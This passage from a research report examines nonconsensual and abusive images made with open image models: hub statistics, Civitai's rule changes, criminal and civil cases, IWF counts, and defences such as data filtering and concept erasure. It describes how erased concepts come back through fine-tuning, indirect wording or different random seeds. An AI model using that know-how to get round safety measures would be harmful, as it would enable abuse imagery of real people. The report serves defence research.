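The hundred most popular models accounted for about a tenth of the downloads, so demand was spread over a very large number of subjects. Of those hundred models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. Most of the subjects were actors or musicians, but 14 were adult performers and 13 were internet personalities. The "Celebrity" tag was used loosely, and one person with that tag, known from Instagram, had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

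Unlike Wang and colleagues, Hawkins and colleagues chose the sample for the second part of their study without looking for harm. They collected models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, left out those with few downloads, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. The Civitai part of the sample contains only LoRAs.

| Models checked | Number | Identifiable person | Sexual content in the title |
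|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 11% | 3.3% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 14.5% | 3.4% |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 35% | 5.3% |

By December 2024, four months after Flux came out, models of identifiable people made up 44 percent of the new Flux LoRAs in the Civitai sample. Across both hubs and both model families, 96 percent of the models of real people depicted women.

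In this sample, 3 to 5 percent of the models advertised sexual content in the title, compared with 76 percent in Wang and colleagues' count. Most of that gap comes from how each group searched. Titles also understate the sexual use of models, particularly those of real people. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people at the time, so uploaders had a reason to keep sexual terms out of their titles. Among the "Celebrity" models, 46 had the tag "nsfw" but 4,998 had the tag "sexy".

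For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate images with the models, so they could not measure how sexual or realistic the images would be.

The two studies also disagree about the number of these models. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 on Civitai alone, and Wang and colleagues found 935 on all eight hubs about a year and a half later. Some of the drop is probably real, because Civitai banned such models in between. But in July 2025, the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that it had found over 5,000 such models, which users had moved to Hugging Face after Civitai's ban.

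The later study probably missed most of those. It found that 80 percent of the Hugging Face repositories that serve as archives for CivArchive had a missing or empty description, which would leave little for a keyword search to match or for GPT-5 to read. The total of 23,947 is therefore least reliable for models of real people.

### What people ask for and pay for

Civitai's bounties show what some users want made. A user describes a model or picture and offers a reward in Buzz, the site's currency, which sold for a dollar per 1,000. Other users compete to fill the request. Soon after the feature launched, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described a request for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online.

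Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, analysed 4,847 bounty requests posted on Civitai between October 2023 and January 2025. They identified adult requests from Civitai's own ratings of the example pictures. They used GPT-4.1 to sort the remaining requests by theme and to look for real people in the titles and descriptions of the adult ones. A person then checked each request that GPT-4.1 had flagged as depicting someone real.

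Adult content accounted for 48 percent of all bounties and, by September 2024, more than half of each week's new ones. "Adult" here starts at Civitai's "R" rating, which covers partial nudity and graphic violence. About 17 percent of all bounties had an example picture with the site's most explicit rating. Most bounties (2,984) asked for a LoRA rather than a picture, so whoever fulfilled the request produced a tool that others could reuse.

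The researchers confirmed 323 requests for real people, or about 7 percent of the total. Of these, 289 were for women, 31 for men and one for a non-binary person, while the other two named either several people or no one specific. Actors were the largest group. Four requests were supposedly for pictures of the requester or their spouse, which nobody on the site could verify.

Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly for adult content. That is weak evidence that the other requesters had harmless intentions, since a LoRA trained on ordinary photographs of someone can be combined with a model that draws nudity. For the same reason, the study can't be used to estimate how many people wanted sexual pictures.

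Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some on the site when they wrote their paper. Civitai also had a notice for requests involving real people, which limited them to non-commercial, work-safe images and explained how the person depicted could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86 percent of the non-adult requests for real people but only 58 percent of the adult ones.

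Adult bounties paid $6.00 on average and other bounties $5.30, for a total of about $27,000. Some requesters mentioned paying extra outside the system, so the real total was higher, but these amounts would still interest hobbyists more than businesses.

### Selling models outside the hubs

The more organised trade takes place through links in the models' descriptions. Wang and colleagues found external links in 5,405 of the models they collected. Of the 1,393 different links, 43 percent led to sites where people pay for access, such as Patreon and Ko-fi. One developer offered a reduced version of a model free on Civitai and sold the full version on Patreon. Another advertised custom LoRA training and linked to a shop that also sold images and showed over 3,000 payments.

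To look for coordinated selling, the researchers grouped models whose descriptions shared a link or pointed to one another, and found 398 groups covering 5,090 models. They call these groups campaigns, which may be too strong a word for some of them, since two models from a hobbyist who put the same Patreon link on both would count as a campaign.

The largest group looks more like a business. It had 668 models on three hubs, mostly for making pornography and protected characters. Nearly all of them linked to the same order form, which listed prices for 649 characters and art styles, and to the same record of 914 completed commissions.

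In another group, 40 models for pornography or deepfakes were used to attract people to advertisements for a separate service, which creates social media accounts in bulk, builds up followers and earns money from advertising. The service targeted TikTok and RedNote, which both forbid this.

The study found that 3,930 of the models can be used without downloading them, through two companies that run models for paying users. Almost all of them are available at Runware. Neither company discloses how often people use these models.

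Code from 1,102 projects on GitHub, the software-sharing site, referred to at least one of the models, but the researchers judged only 15 of these projects to be designed for harmful services. Many of the others were general image-generation tools, and some were research. GitHub's policy, *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, makes a similar distinction. It bans projects that promote sexual images of people without their consent, and GitHub looks at how a project is configured and marketed to decide whether it breaks the rule.

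### What happened when Civitai tightened its rules

Civitai has changed its rules several times under outside pressure. In December 2023, after a 404 Media investigation, it began blocking nude images of certain celebrities and altering requests with mature themes to keep children out of the pictures. 404 Media reported in *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* that OctoML, a business partner, stopped working with the site anyway.

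Payment companies had more influence. On 23 April 2025, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, several fetishes and guns pointed at people. It also stopped users from earning money with real people's likenesses and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributed the changes to payment processors, while Civitai's announcement referred more broadly to scrutiny from regulators, legislators and the public.

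The next day, a large number of Civitai models appeared on CivArchive. The largest monthly spike in Wang and colleagues' data came in April 2025, when CivArchive held 62 percent of new listings. Of those CivArchive listings, 79 percent were dated 24 April. Combined with Civitai's figure for the month, these shares imply at least about 570 listings in one day.

CivArchive and its contributors seem to have copied the models to save them, because they expected Civitai to start deleting models. Every CivArchive model in the study was a copy of a listing on another hub, so the developers need not have done anything. The researchers instead call this a migration and suggest that the new policy may have influenced where developers chose to publish.

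Developers did not leave Civitai, which had 451 new purpose-built harmful models in April and 446 in May. These counts show no sign that stricter rules discouraged people from uploading. The comparison is a little weaker than it seems, because the researchers updated their data in May 2026, and models that Civitai had deleted by then would be missing from both months.

Despite the changes, Civitai announced that it would suspend card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On the same day it banned all models of real people. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Maiberg (2025) expected the ban to hamper the makers of nonconsensual pornography, "at least temporarily". Civitai cited new laws on deepfakes in its announcement and wrote that it had to comply to remain accessible to the wider public.

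404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that TensorArt, also under pressure from payment processors, was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities.

### How banned models stay available

Models can survive on other sites because hubs copy them. The study found that hubs had copied 40.76 percent of the models from one another, but this includes all 8,318 listings on CivArchive, a site whose purpose is to copy models. On the other seven hubs, about 9 percent of models were marked as copies.

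The second is that 11.99 percent remained available after a ban. That percentage covers only CivArchive's listings, 997 of which led to models that Civitai had removed. Those 997 are about 4 percent of all the models in the study. The number of banned models still in circulation must be higher than 997, given the 5,000 models of real people that 404 Media found on Hugging Face.

CivArchive has no published content policy or procedure for requesting removal. It doesn't need to store many files because its listings can link to copies on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 linked files to 942 repositories belonging to 424 accounts. Only about 12 percent of the repositories had Hugging Face's warning label for adult material.

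Hugging Face prohibits content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented", as Hawkins and colleagues noted. They found no mention of consent for any of the models of real people in their sample. But the company relies heavily on users to report violations, and users are unlikely to report a file with no description and an uninformative name.

Some developers also dislike the copying because it takes visitors away from their own pages. Four of them pasted a long string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 models. The odd text makes unauthorised copies easy to find with a search engine and may cause a hub with strict political moderation to delete the copies.

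Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share hashes of the models they remove, though they did not test this. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so a hub could recognise a removed model whatever its name or description. This should work well against bulk archiving. Two of the Hugging Face repositories, for example, held the same 9,982 files, including 365 of the models in the study. It would not catch a file that someone had altered even slightly, and it depends on sites that may not want to cooperate.

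### The rules in 2026

In October 2025, Civitai made Civitai Green a standalone site for safe-for-work content that accepts card payments (Civitai, 2025). The main site kept its adult content but could not offer the same payment options.

Civitai split its service further in April 2026, moving its full catalogue and adult community to a .red site that accepts only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*. Sogni is competing for Civitai's users, so its account may not be neutral, but Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* also refer to the .red site as live. Civitai therefore still offers adult models, but further from the site that most newcomers see. Nothing suggests that Civitai has lifted its separate ban on real people.

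Developers of base models can also impose rules on hubs. On 31 July 2025, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, began prohibiting sexually explicit uses of its models. From 30 July, users could no longer run the company's core models in Civitai's own image generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

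## What harm to people has been traced to open image models?

An investigator tracing harm to an open model has to show that an image harmed someone, that software generated it, and which model the software used. Police and specialist bodies have often established the first two, but have seldom identified the model. The most serious cases involve sexual images of children.

### Models trained on survivors' images

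Some of the firmest evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that is legally allowed to view child sexual abuse material and works to get it removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a survivor it calls Olivia, now in her twenties. Analysts know her from photographs of her abuse as a young child and have found free LoRAs that offenders trained on them. In December 2025, the analysts found 202 models on one dark-web forum, including some that reproduce the likenesses of identified victims and child actors.

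The report does not name the base models that these files modify, but anyone who runs a LoRA at home almost certainly runs it on an open base model. The analysts have therefore linked open models as a class, but not any particular developer's model, to harm to identifiable people.

Most evidence on how child sexual abuse images affect survivors predates image generators. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70 percent of survivors constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen images of their abuse. New synthetic images of the same people could plausibly worsen that fear, but the survey was too early to measure this.

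The Foundation also argues that AI-made material increases the risk of offenders abusing children in person, which is harder to show. It cites a 2021 survey of 5,171 people in which 37 percent reported seeking contact with children after viewing abuse material. The survey covered abuse material in general, and its answers cannot show whether viewing the material caused people to seek contact.

### Criminal cases that name Stable Diffusion

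In May 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending obscene material to a child under 16. In *United States v. Anderegg*, they allege that he made thousands of images with Stable Diffusion, citing evidence from his laptop. The investigation began after Instagram reported his account. The model's developer could not have reported him, because it does not see what people generate on their own computers.

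In February 2025, the judge dismissed the possession charge because the US Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The ruling concerned images that do not show a real child. The Internet Watch Foundation reads the ruling as leaving private possession of such images partly legal but not protecting their production. The government appealed the dismissal, and the other charges went ahead. At that point, prosecutors had formally alleged the link to Stable Diffusion and had some forensic evidence for it, but no jury had tested the claim.

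The Guardian reported in April 2024 that magistrates in Poole, England, had barred a convicted sex offender from using AI image generators without police permission, in an order that specifically mentioned Stable Diffusion. The order restricts his future conduct, so it is not in itself a finding that he had used the program to offend.

Not every conviction for AI-made abuse images is evidence about open text-to-image models, because some offenders used other software. In October 2024, a court in Bolton sentenced a man to 18 years in prison for offences that included turning photographs of real children into abuse images with Daz 3D, a character-modelling program that has AI features.

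### The lawsuit against SpaceXAI and Stability AI

The best-known civil case began as a complaint about a hosted tool. On 16 March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers sued Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, named no other developer in the proposed class action (*Class Action Complaint*, 2026). In its announcement, the firm attributed the images in the case to xAI's Grok and accused the company of profiting from apps that licensed its technology (Lieff Cabraser, 2026).

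In July, two more plaintiffs joined the case, one from Wyoming and one from Wisconsin, and the amended complaint added Stability AI as a defendant. The complaint connects Stability AI to the three original plaintiffs by alleging that the app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", according to *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, an NPR report carried by WHYY.

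In March, the lawyers attributed these three plaintiffs' images to Grok alone, and four months later they also blamed another company's model. Both claims could be true, since an app can use several models. But even with a known perpetrator and a known phone, the lawyers needed time to work out what the app ran on, and their answer is still an allegation.

All five plaintiffs say that someone altered photographs taken when they were under age. They accuse the companies of producing abuse material, benefiting from sex trafficking ventures, creating a public nuisance, negligence and defective design. They want money and better safeguards. Neither company responded to NPR's requests for comment, and no court is known to have ruled on whether the allegations are true.

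The argument against Stability AI depends on what it could have done before releasing the weights. The company told The Verge in 2022 that it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Some users objected, and researchers from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and elsewhere later found that version 2 was much less popular than the versions before and after it. They also found that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of sexual content. Annika Martin, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, argues that the company removed its safeguards to win users back.

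The research provides stronger evidence for the sequence of events than for the motive. Stable Diffusion 2 also had a new text encoder, which changed how it responded to familiar prompts, so people had other reasons to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues found signs of suppressed sexual content in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, so later versions were not unrestricted either. The plaintiffs would still have to show which version the app used and whether someone had altered it first.

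### Why an image rarely identifies its model

A picture doesn't have to contain any record of how it was made. Image software sometimes writes the names of the model and any LoRAs into the file's metadata, but the Internet Watch Foundation warns that this information can often be removed entirely. The best evidence is usually on the device that made the picture, where police may find the software and the model files. This helps explain why prosecutors in Wisconsin could name a model, while analysts who find an image on a website usually can't.

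Harm from "nudify" services, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude or sexual image, is also hard to trace to a specific model. The user sees an app or a chatbot, the model runs on the operator's server, and many operators do not disclose which model they use. Lieff Cabraser alleges that such apps are built on Stability AI's open models. This is technically plausible, but showing it for a particular app requires the operator's records, the app's code or a careful technical investigation.

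In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudify apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or passed on the images. A youth court in Badajoz later sentenced 15 minors to a year's probation. The harm and who was responsible for it are well established, but the case provides little evidence about open models because the prosecution did not have to prove which model the app used.

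Sometimes it isn't clear whether AI was involved. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that these images may come from any kind of editing. The reports show that more children are seeking help, but not how much of the increase is due to generative models.

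Uncertainty about whether an image is synthetic can also help people who photographed real abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes a "deepfake defence", in which an offender claims that genuine evidence is synthetic and shows no real child. An investigator may then have to prove that a picture did not come from a model, which can be as hard as proving that it did.

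### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The Foundation's figures are the most useful regular count of AI-made abuse material, but they are easy to misread. Analysts count images and videos that they have found or the public has reported, and only those that meet the British legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The main totals cover only realistic material. Drawings and other non-photographic images fall under a separate law, and analysts count them separately.

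| Period | Realistic AI still images | Realistic AI videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not in this count |

The 2024 figure for still images is the two-year total of 15,036 in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, minus the 2025 total and the 13 videos.

Headlines in October 2026 reported that the first half of the year had already passed the total for 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, compared the 6,310 images from that half-year with 4,512 for 2025. The Foundation's published figure for 2025 is 4,586, which makes the increase 38 percent. This discrepancy matters less than the low 2025 total, which was about a third below the number of still images in 2024. Even so, analysts found images in the first half of 2026 at about 1.8 times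 the average rate of 2024.

Analysts believe that offenders moved from still images to video in 2025 as several open video models came out, which would fit the drop in images and the jump in videos, but they do not record this systematically. The Internet Watch Foundation acknowledges that the totals also depend on where analysts search. The 8,029 images and videos of 2025 came from 491 reports, an average of 16 each, so a few large collections can change a year's total substantially.

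AI-made images were about 1 percent of the 449,298 abuse images that analysts recorded in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The true share may be higher, because some synthetic images look so much like photographs that analysts recognise them only because they know the child and that the pictured event never happened. Analysts could easily mistake a similar image of an unfamiliar child for a photograph. These figures don't measure the number of victims, since one child can appear in many images.

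The published totals don't break down the material by model, so they don't show how much came from Stable Diffusion or any other system. Analysts instead rely on what offenders write to one another. On that basis, the Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for making this material, because they run offline and without moderation. Some dark-web forums ban members who use hosted models, fearing that the companies could identify users.

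This is good evidence about those forums, whose members care a great deal about anonymity, but weaker evidence about other people, such as a teenager with a nudify app. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) also gives open models a large role, describing the diffusion models released in 2021 and 2022 as a step change that allowed misuse by people with and without technical skills.

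### Abuse images in the LAION-5B training set

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public collection of about 5.85 billion image links and captions, included links to child sexual abuse material. Developers had trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of the collection. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, largely by comparing them with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Outside specialists, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, confirmed many of them. Thiel thought the true number was probably much higher, because many links had stopped working and fingerprints can match only images already catalogued.

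This specialist finding about the training data is firmer than most of the evidence about what models produce. The images' effect on the models is less certain. Thiel wrote that their presence did not necessarily change the output drastically, since a model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned from adult pornography. Repeated copies of one victim's images were a greater concern, because they could make the model more likely to reproduce that person.

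LAION, the German non-profit behind the collection, took it offline that month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. Around the same time, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page, but others kept sharing copies. Cleaning the collection does not change the models developers had already trained on it, and thousands of the shared models that Wang and colleagues counted are still based on those models.

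The finding matters to the class action because Lieff Cabraser alleges that Stability AI trained its models on abuse material. A link to an image in LAION-5B does not prove that a particular version learned from that image, since developers trained each version separately and used filtered parts of the collection. The plaintiffs would also need to connect the training to the images of themselves that someone made from their photographs.

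### Harm involving Grok and other hosted tools

Several of the most widely reported incidents did not involve open models. From late 2025 into early 2026, people used xAI's tools to make large numbers of pictures of women and children undressed to bikinis or less. WHYY reported that countries including Indonesia, Malaysia and the UK responded with investigations or temporary bans. People made these images on xAI's servers, so the incidents are evidence about the company's safeguards, not about what happens when model weights are public.

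The same applies to the Wyoming plaintiff in the class action. She alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos of her from one childhood photograph. Police charged him with child exploitation offences, but he died soon afterwards, so no criminal trial will test the evidence. According to the complaint, the company sent only one report about her to the US clearing house for such cases, left out the images, and did not give investigators the stepfather's internet address despite repeated requests.

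Those allegations would make no sense against the developer of a model that someone runs at home. The operator of a hosted tool can record each request and the account behind it, and investigators and courts can then examine those records. This also makes it easier to blame hosted tools for harm, so counts of known incidents are a poor measure of which kind of model does more harm.

Other suits against the company are easy to confuse with this one. A federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In what appears to be the same case, KQED reported that the judge also let the plaintiffs keep using pseudonyms. These procedural rulings don't decide whether the company is liable. In a third suit, filed on 26 August, a survivor of childhood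 abuse alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of that abuse, according to the Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*.

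## What can still prevent harmful images once a model's weights are public?

The operator of a hosted tool such as Grok can change its safeguards after a scandal, but the developer of an open model has to put most safeguards in place before release, by choosing the training pictures or altering the weights. After release, protection depends on the people who run the model for others and on the law.

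### Filtering the training data

A model has more trouble drawing things that were missing from its training images. The earliest defence is therefore to filter harmful images out of the training data, which doesn't rely on a separate checker that users can switch off.

Stability AI tried filtering the training data in November 2022. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, it used a classifier to estimate how likely each LAION picture was to be pornographic, and removed those that scored above 0.1. A threshold that low also removes many harmless pictures. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a threshold of 0.98, so that the filter removed only pictures rated almost certain to be pornographic. Stability AI explained that the strict filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the training set, which made it harder to get good pictures of people. The new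 text encoder may have caused some of the complaints about version 2.0, but the company's reversal is fairly good evidence that the filter made the model worse.

Developers of newer open models also report filtering their training data. Stability AI says it filtered out sexual content for Stable Diffusion 3. Black Forest Labs says it removed several kinds of adult material and known child abuse images from the data for FLUX.2 [dev], then trained the model further to resist abuse. Outsiders can't check these claims against the data, which the companies have not published, but they can test the models. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, prompts for explicit pornography succeeded 97.6 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 83.4 percent on Stable Diffusion 3 and 70.7 percent on SDXL. The rate for Stable Diffusion 3 is probably too high because the researchers used that model to select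 the prompts. Even so, a developer's report of filtering is weak evidence that the model can't draw the filtered subject.

Removing abuse images from the training data isn't enough either because, as Thiel pointed out, a model can combine things it has learned separately. To prevent this, a developer has to remove most sexual content or most images of children. Anyone with the weights can still train the model later on what the developer left out.

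### How concept erasure works

Retraining a model on cleaner data is expensive, so researchers have developed concept erasure, which alters a finished model's weights so that the model no longer produces a given concept, such as nudity or the style of Van Gogh.

A widely used method from 2023, ESD, needs no pictures of the subject. It starts with two copies of the model and freezes one of them. The frozen copy looks at a noisy picture and estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt "Van Gogh" and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two estimates is the push that the name gives to the picture. ESD then trains the other copy to push the opposite way whenever it gets the name. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the training target as

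$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_{\theta^*}$ is the frozen copy's noise estimate for the unfinished picture $z_t$ at step $t$, $c$ is the subject to erase, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, and $\eta$ sets how far the target moves away from the subject. Suppose the frozen copy's estimate for one number in the grid is 0.5 with the empty prompt and 0.6 with "Van Gogh". If $\eta$ is 1, the target is $0.5 - (0.6 - 0.5) = 0.4$.

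Other methods differ mainly in which weights they change and how. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new cross-attention weights directly, without training. The calculation includes a term that protects other subjects. MACE and TRCE fine-tune the model to remove many subjects at once.

### What erasure removes and what it damages

Zhang and colleagues applied several of these methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced a harmful picture. The last column is an automatic score of how well pictures match harmless prompts, where higher is better.

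| Method | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing content | Illegal activities | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 73.7 | 30.97 |
| UCE | 61.8 | 37.5 | 73.0 | 43.9 | 29.65 |
| MACE | 19.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 15.3 | 25.08 |
| TRCE | 3.2 | 11.4 | 29.9 | 40.1 | 30.48 |

The erasure method MACE removed the most harmful content overall but did the most damage to ordinary pictures. TRCE nearly eliminated pornography with little such damage, but failed on 40 percent of the prompts about illegal activities. Theft, drug dealing and forgery are harder to erase together because they look less alike than pornographic pictures do. Two other methods left the model unusable when the researchers applied them to copyrighted or political subjects.

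These results come from plainly worded prompts. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) also tests inputs other than text, and concludes that current methods mostly break the link between words and pictures without fully removing the subject, so the model can still draw it, but no longer does when a prompt names it. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found that indirect wording can also bring the subject back, and that erasing a subject affects related ones and can attach attributes to the wrong object.

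Some failures need no special input. Every picture starts from a random grid, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that an erased model can pass a test with one starting grid and fail with others, which the paper calls a "safety illusion". If a model failed on 5 percent of starting grids, someone who made 20 pictures would have a 64 percent chance of at least one failure. A benchmark that makes one picture per prompt would miss many of these failures.

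*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that whoever chooses what to erase could also use these methods for censorship, or accidentally suppress legitimate art and teaching material. A user who gets a poor picture of a political protest can't easily tell whether the developer erased the subject or the model was never good at depicting it.

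### Harmless fine-tuning can bring a subject back

People often fine-tune open models, so erasing harmful content from a model is useful only if the erasure survives fine-tuning. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took models with sexual content erased and briefly trained them on two sets of harmless pictures. For pictures generated from a set of risky prompts, the table gives the percentage that a nudity detector flagged. The last row shows their own method, ResAlign.

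| Model | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ pictures | After DiffusionDB pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, nothing erased | 36.0 | – | – |
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| SafeGen | 12.0 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

AdvUnlearn was the safest of the three older methods at the start but lost most of its effect on the second set, so a low failure rate at release is a poor predictor of how long the protection will last. People doing this training could weaken the protection without wanting harmful pictures or knowing that anyone had erased them.

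A larger comparison gives a more mixed picture. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, fine-tuned models protected by 11 methods and scored how well the protection held:

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

$\Delta$ is the increase in harmful output after fine-tuning, so a score of 0.5 means no change and a higher score means the model became safer. Four of the 11 scored below 0.5 after full fine-tuning on ordinary captioned photographs, and six did after fine-tuning with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi. The paper describes a general safety collapse, which is stronger than these scores support. ESD, for example, improved slightly after fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs, scoring 0.684, although its failure rate more than doubled in Li, Gu and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different pictures, prompts and detectors, so harmless training seems to undo an erasure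 only some of the time.

RECE, which builds on UCE, held up best, with a score of 0.98. Fine-tuning also improved image quality for all 11 methods, partly by repairing damage from the erasure, so someone who checked only image quality would not notice that harmful output had returned.

### Weights that resist retraining

Since ordinary erasure is fragile, several groups have tried to build weights that stay safe under further training. ResAlign does this by including the later training in its objective:

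$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right]$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is high when the model is good at drawing harmful content. $R$, which is unrelated to the score above, penalises changes to ordinary pictures, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The term in brackets measures how much harmful ability returns in $\theta_{\text{FT}}$, a copy of the model after simulated fine-tuning. The program makes many such copies with different pictures and settings, and adjusts the original so that little of this ability returns. Varying the pictures mattered most, cutting the failure rate from 18.3 to 3.2 percent in one test.

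The method takes about an hour on one processor and also works on SDXL and Pony. With Pony, the failure rate was 2.3 percent before fine-tuning and at most 6.7 percent after it. The method protects well against accidents but much less well against someone who wants the harmful content back, because output became more harmful as the share of unsafe training pictures rose. Li, Gu and colleagues doubt that perfect resistance is possible, since anyone can teach the model the erased subject as if it were new. The ability to learn new subjects from a few pictures is why people fine-tune these models.

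Other attempts have run into the same trade-off. *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* introduced an earlier method. Li, Gu and colleagues tested two versions of it, and both made ordinary pictures noticeably worse and still failed on 22 to 28 percent of risky prompts after harmless fine-tuning. Another method, IMMA, made retrained models produce pure noise instead of the forbidden subject, but it also spoiled unrelated subjects.

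*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) scrambles a model's internal representation of a subject while training the model to keep its other abilities. When a model was retrained on Van Gogh's style after ESD had erased it, the style returned by about step 100. With GIFT, it did not return until about step 600, and after that the model mostly copied its training pictures and couldn't apply the style to a new scene such as a cat. The extra 500 steps would delay a determined person by minutes or hours, though the poorer results may be a greater obstacle.

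Aladawi and colleagues' method takes six minutes and hardens a model after another method has erased a subject. They claim in their abstract that later fine-tuning "cannot undo the achieved erasure", but their experiments don't support this. A classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in at most 28.6 percent of pictures, just under the 30 percent that the researchers had chosen to count as a return. An erased golf ball still came back, at the fourth stage of training instead of the first, and with a different erasure method the hardening didn't delay its return at all. The tests covered only these two subjects, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they are an early indication at best.

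### Protection added by whoever runs the model

A school or company that offers an open model to others can add protection around it without changing the weights. In Ethical-Lens, a 2024 system by Cai and colleagues, a language model first rewrites the prompt to remove harmful requests and avoid stereotypes. A classifier based on CLIP then checks the generated image for remaining problems. If it finds any, the system blurs part of the image, changes the people's appearance or has the model generate the image again. The system refuses only the most extreme requests.

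On one set of toxic prompts, SDXL scored 1.86 for safety with Ethical-Lens and 1.54 without it, while the hosted DALL·E 3 scored 1.77. Ethical-Lens blocked 9.7 percent of prompts, about as many as DALL·E 3. Most of the gain was in pictures of public figures and offensive cultural content. The nudity score fell only slightly, from 0.046 to 0.039, so an operator worried mainly about sexual pictures would need another safeguard as well.

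Later systems intervene while the model is generating an image. *M-ErasureBench* includes an add-on that finds the parts of the unfinished image where a forbidden subject is forming and disturbs them, without retraining. Another common approach gives the model a description of what to avoid. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, three methods of this kind cut the failure rate on violent prompts from 74.2 percent to between 17.9 and 24.5 percent, but explicit pornography still got through at least 85.9 percent of the time.

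Adding such a layer to an erased model may not help much, according to *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). A likely reason is that the guidance works by naming the harmful subject, and erasure has broken the connection between that name and images of it.

Anyone who has the weights can run the model without these layers. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) likewise notes that people with the weights can choose their own data and methods for fine-tuning. The layers are useful when the operator wants them, but otherwise the only remaining restraint is legal.

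### The law in the United States

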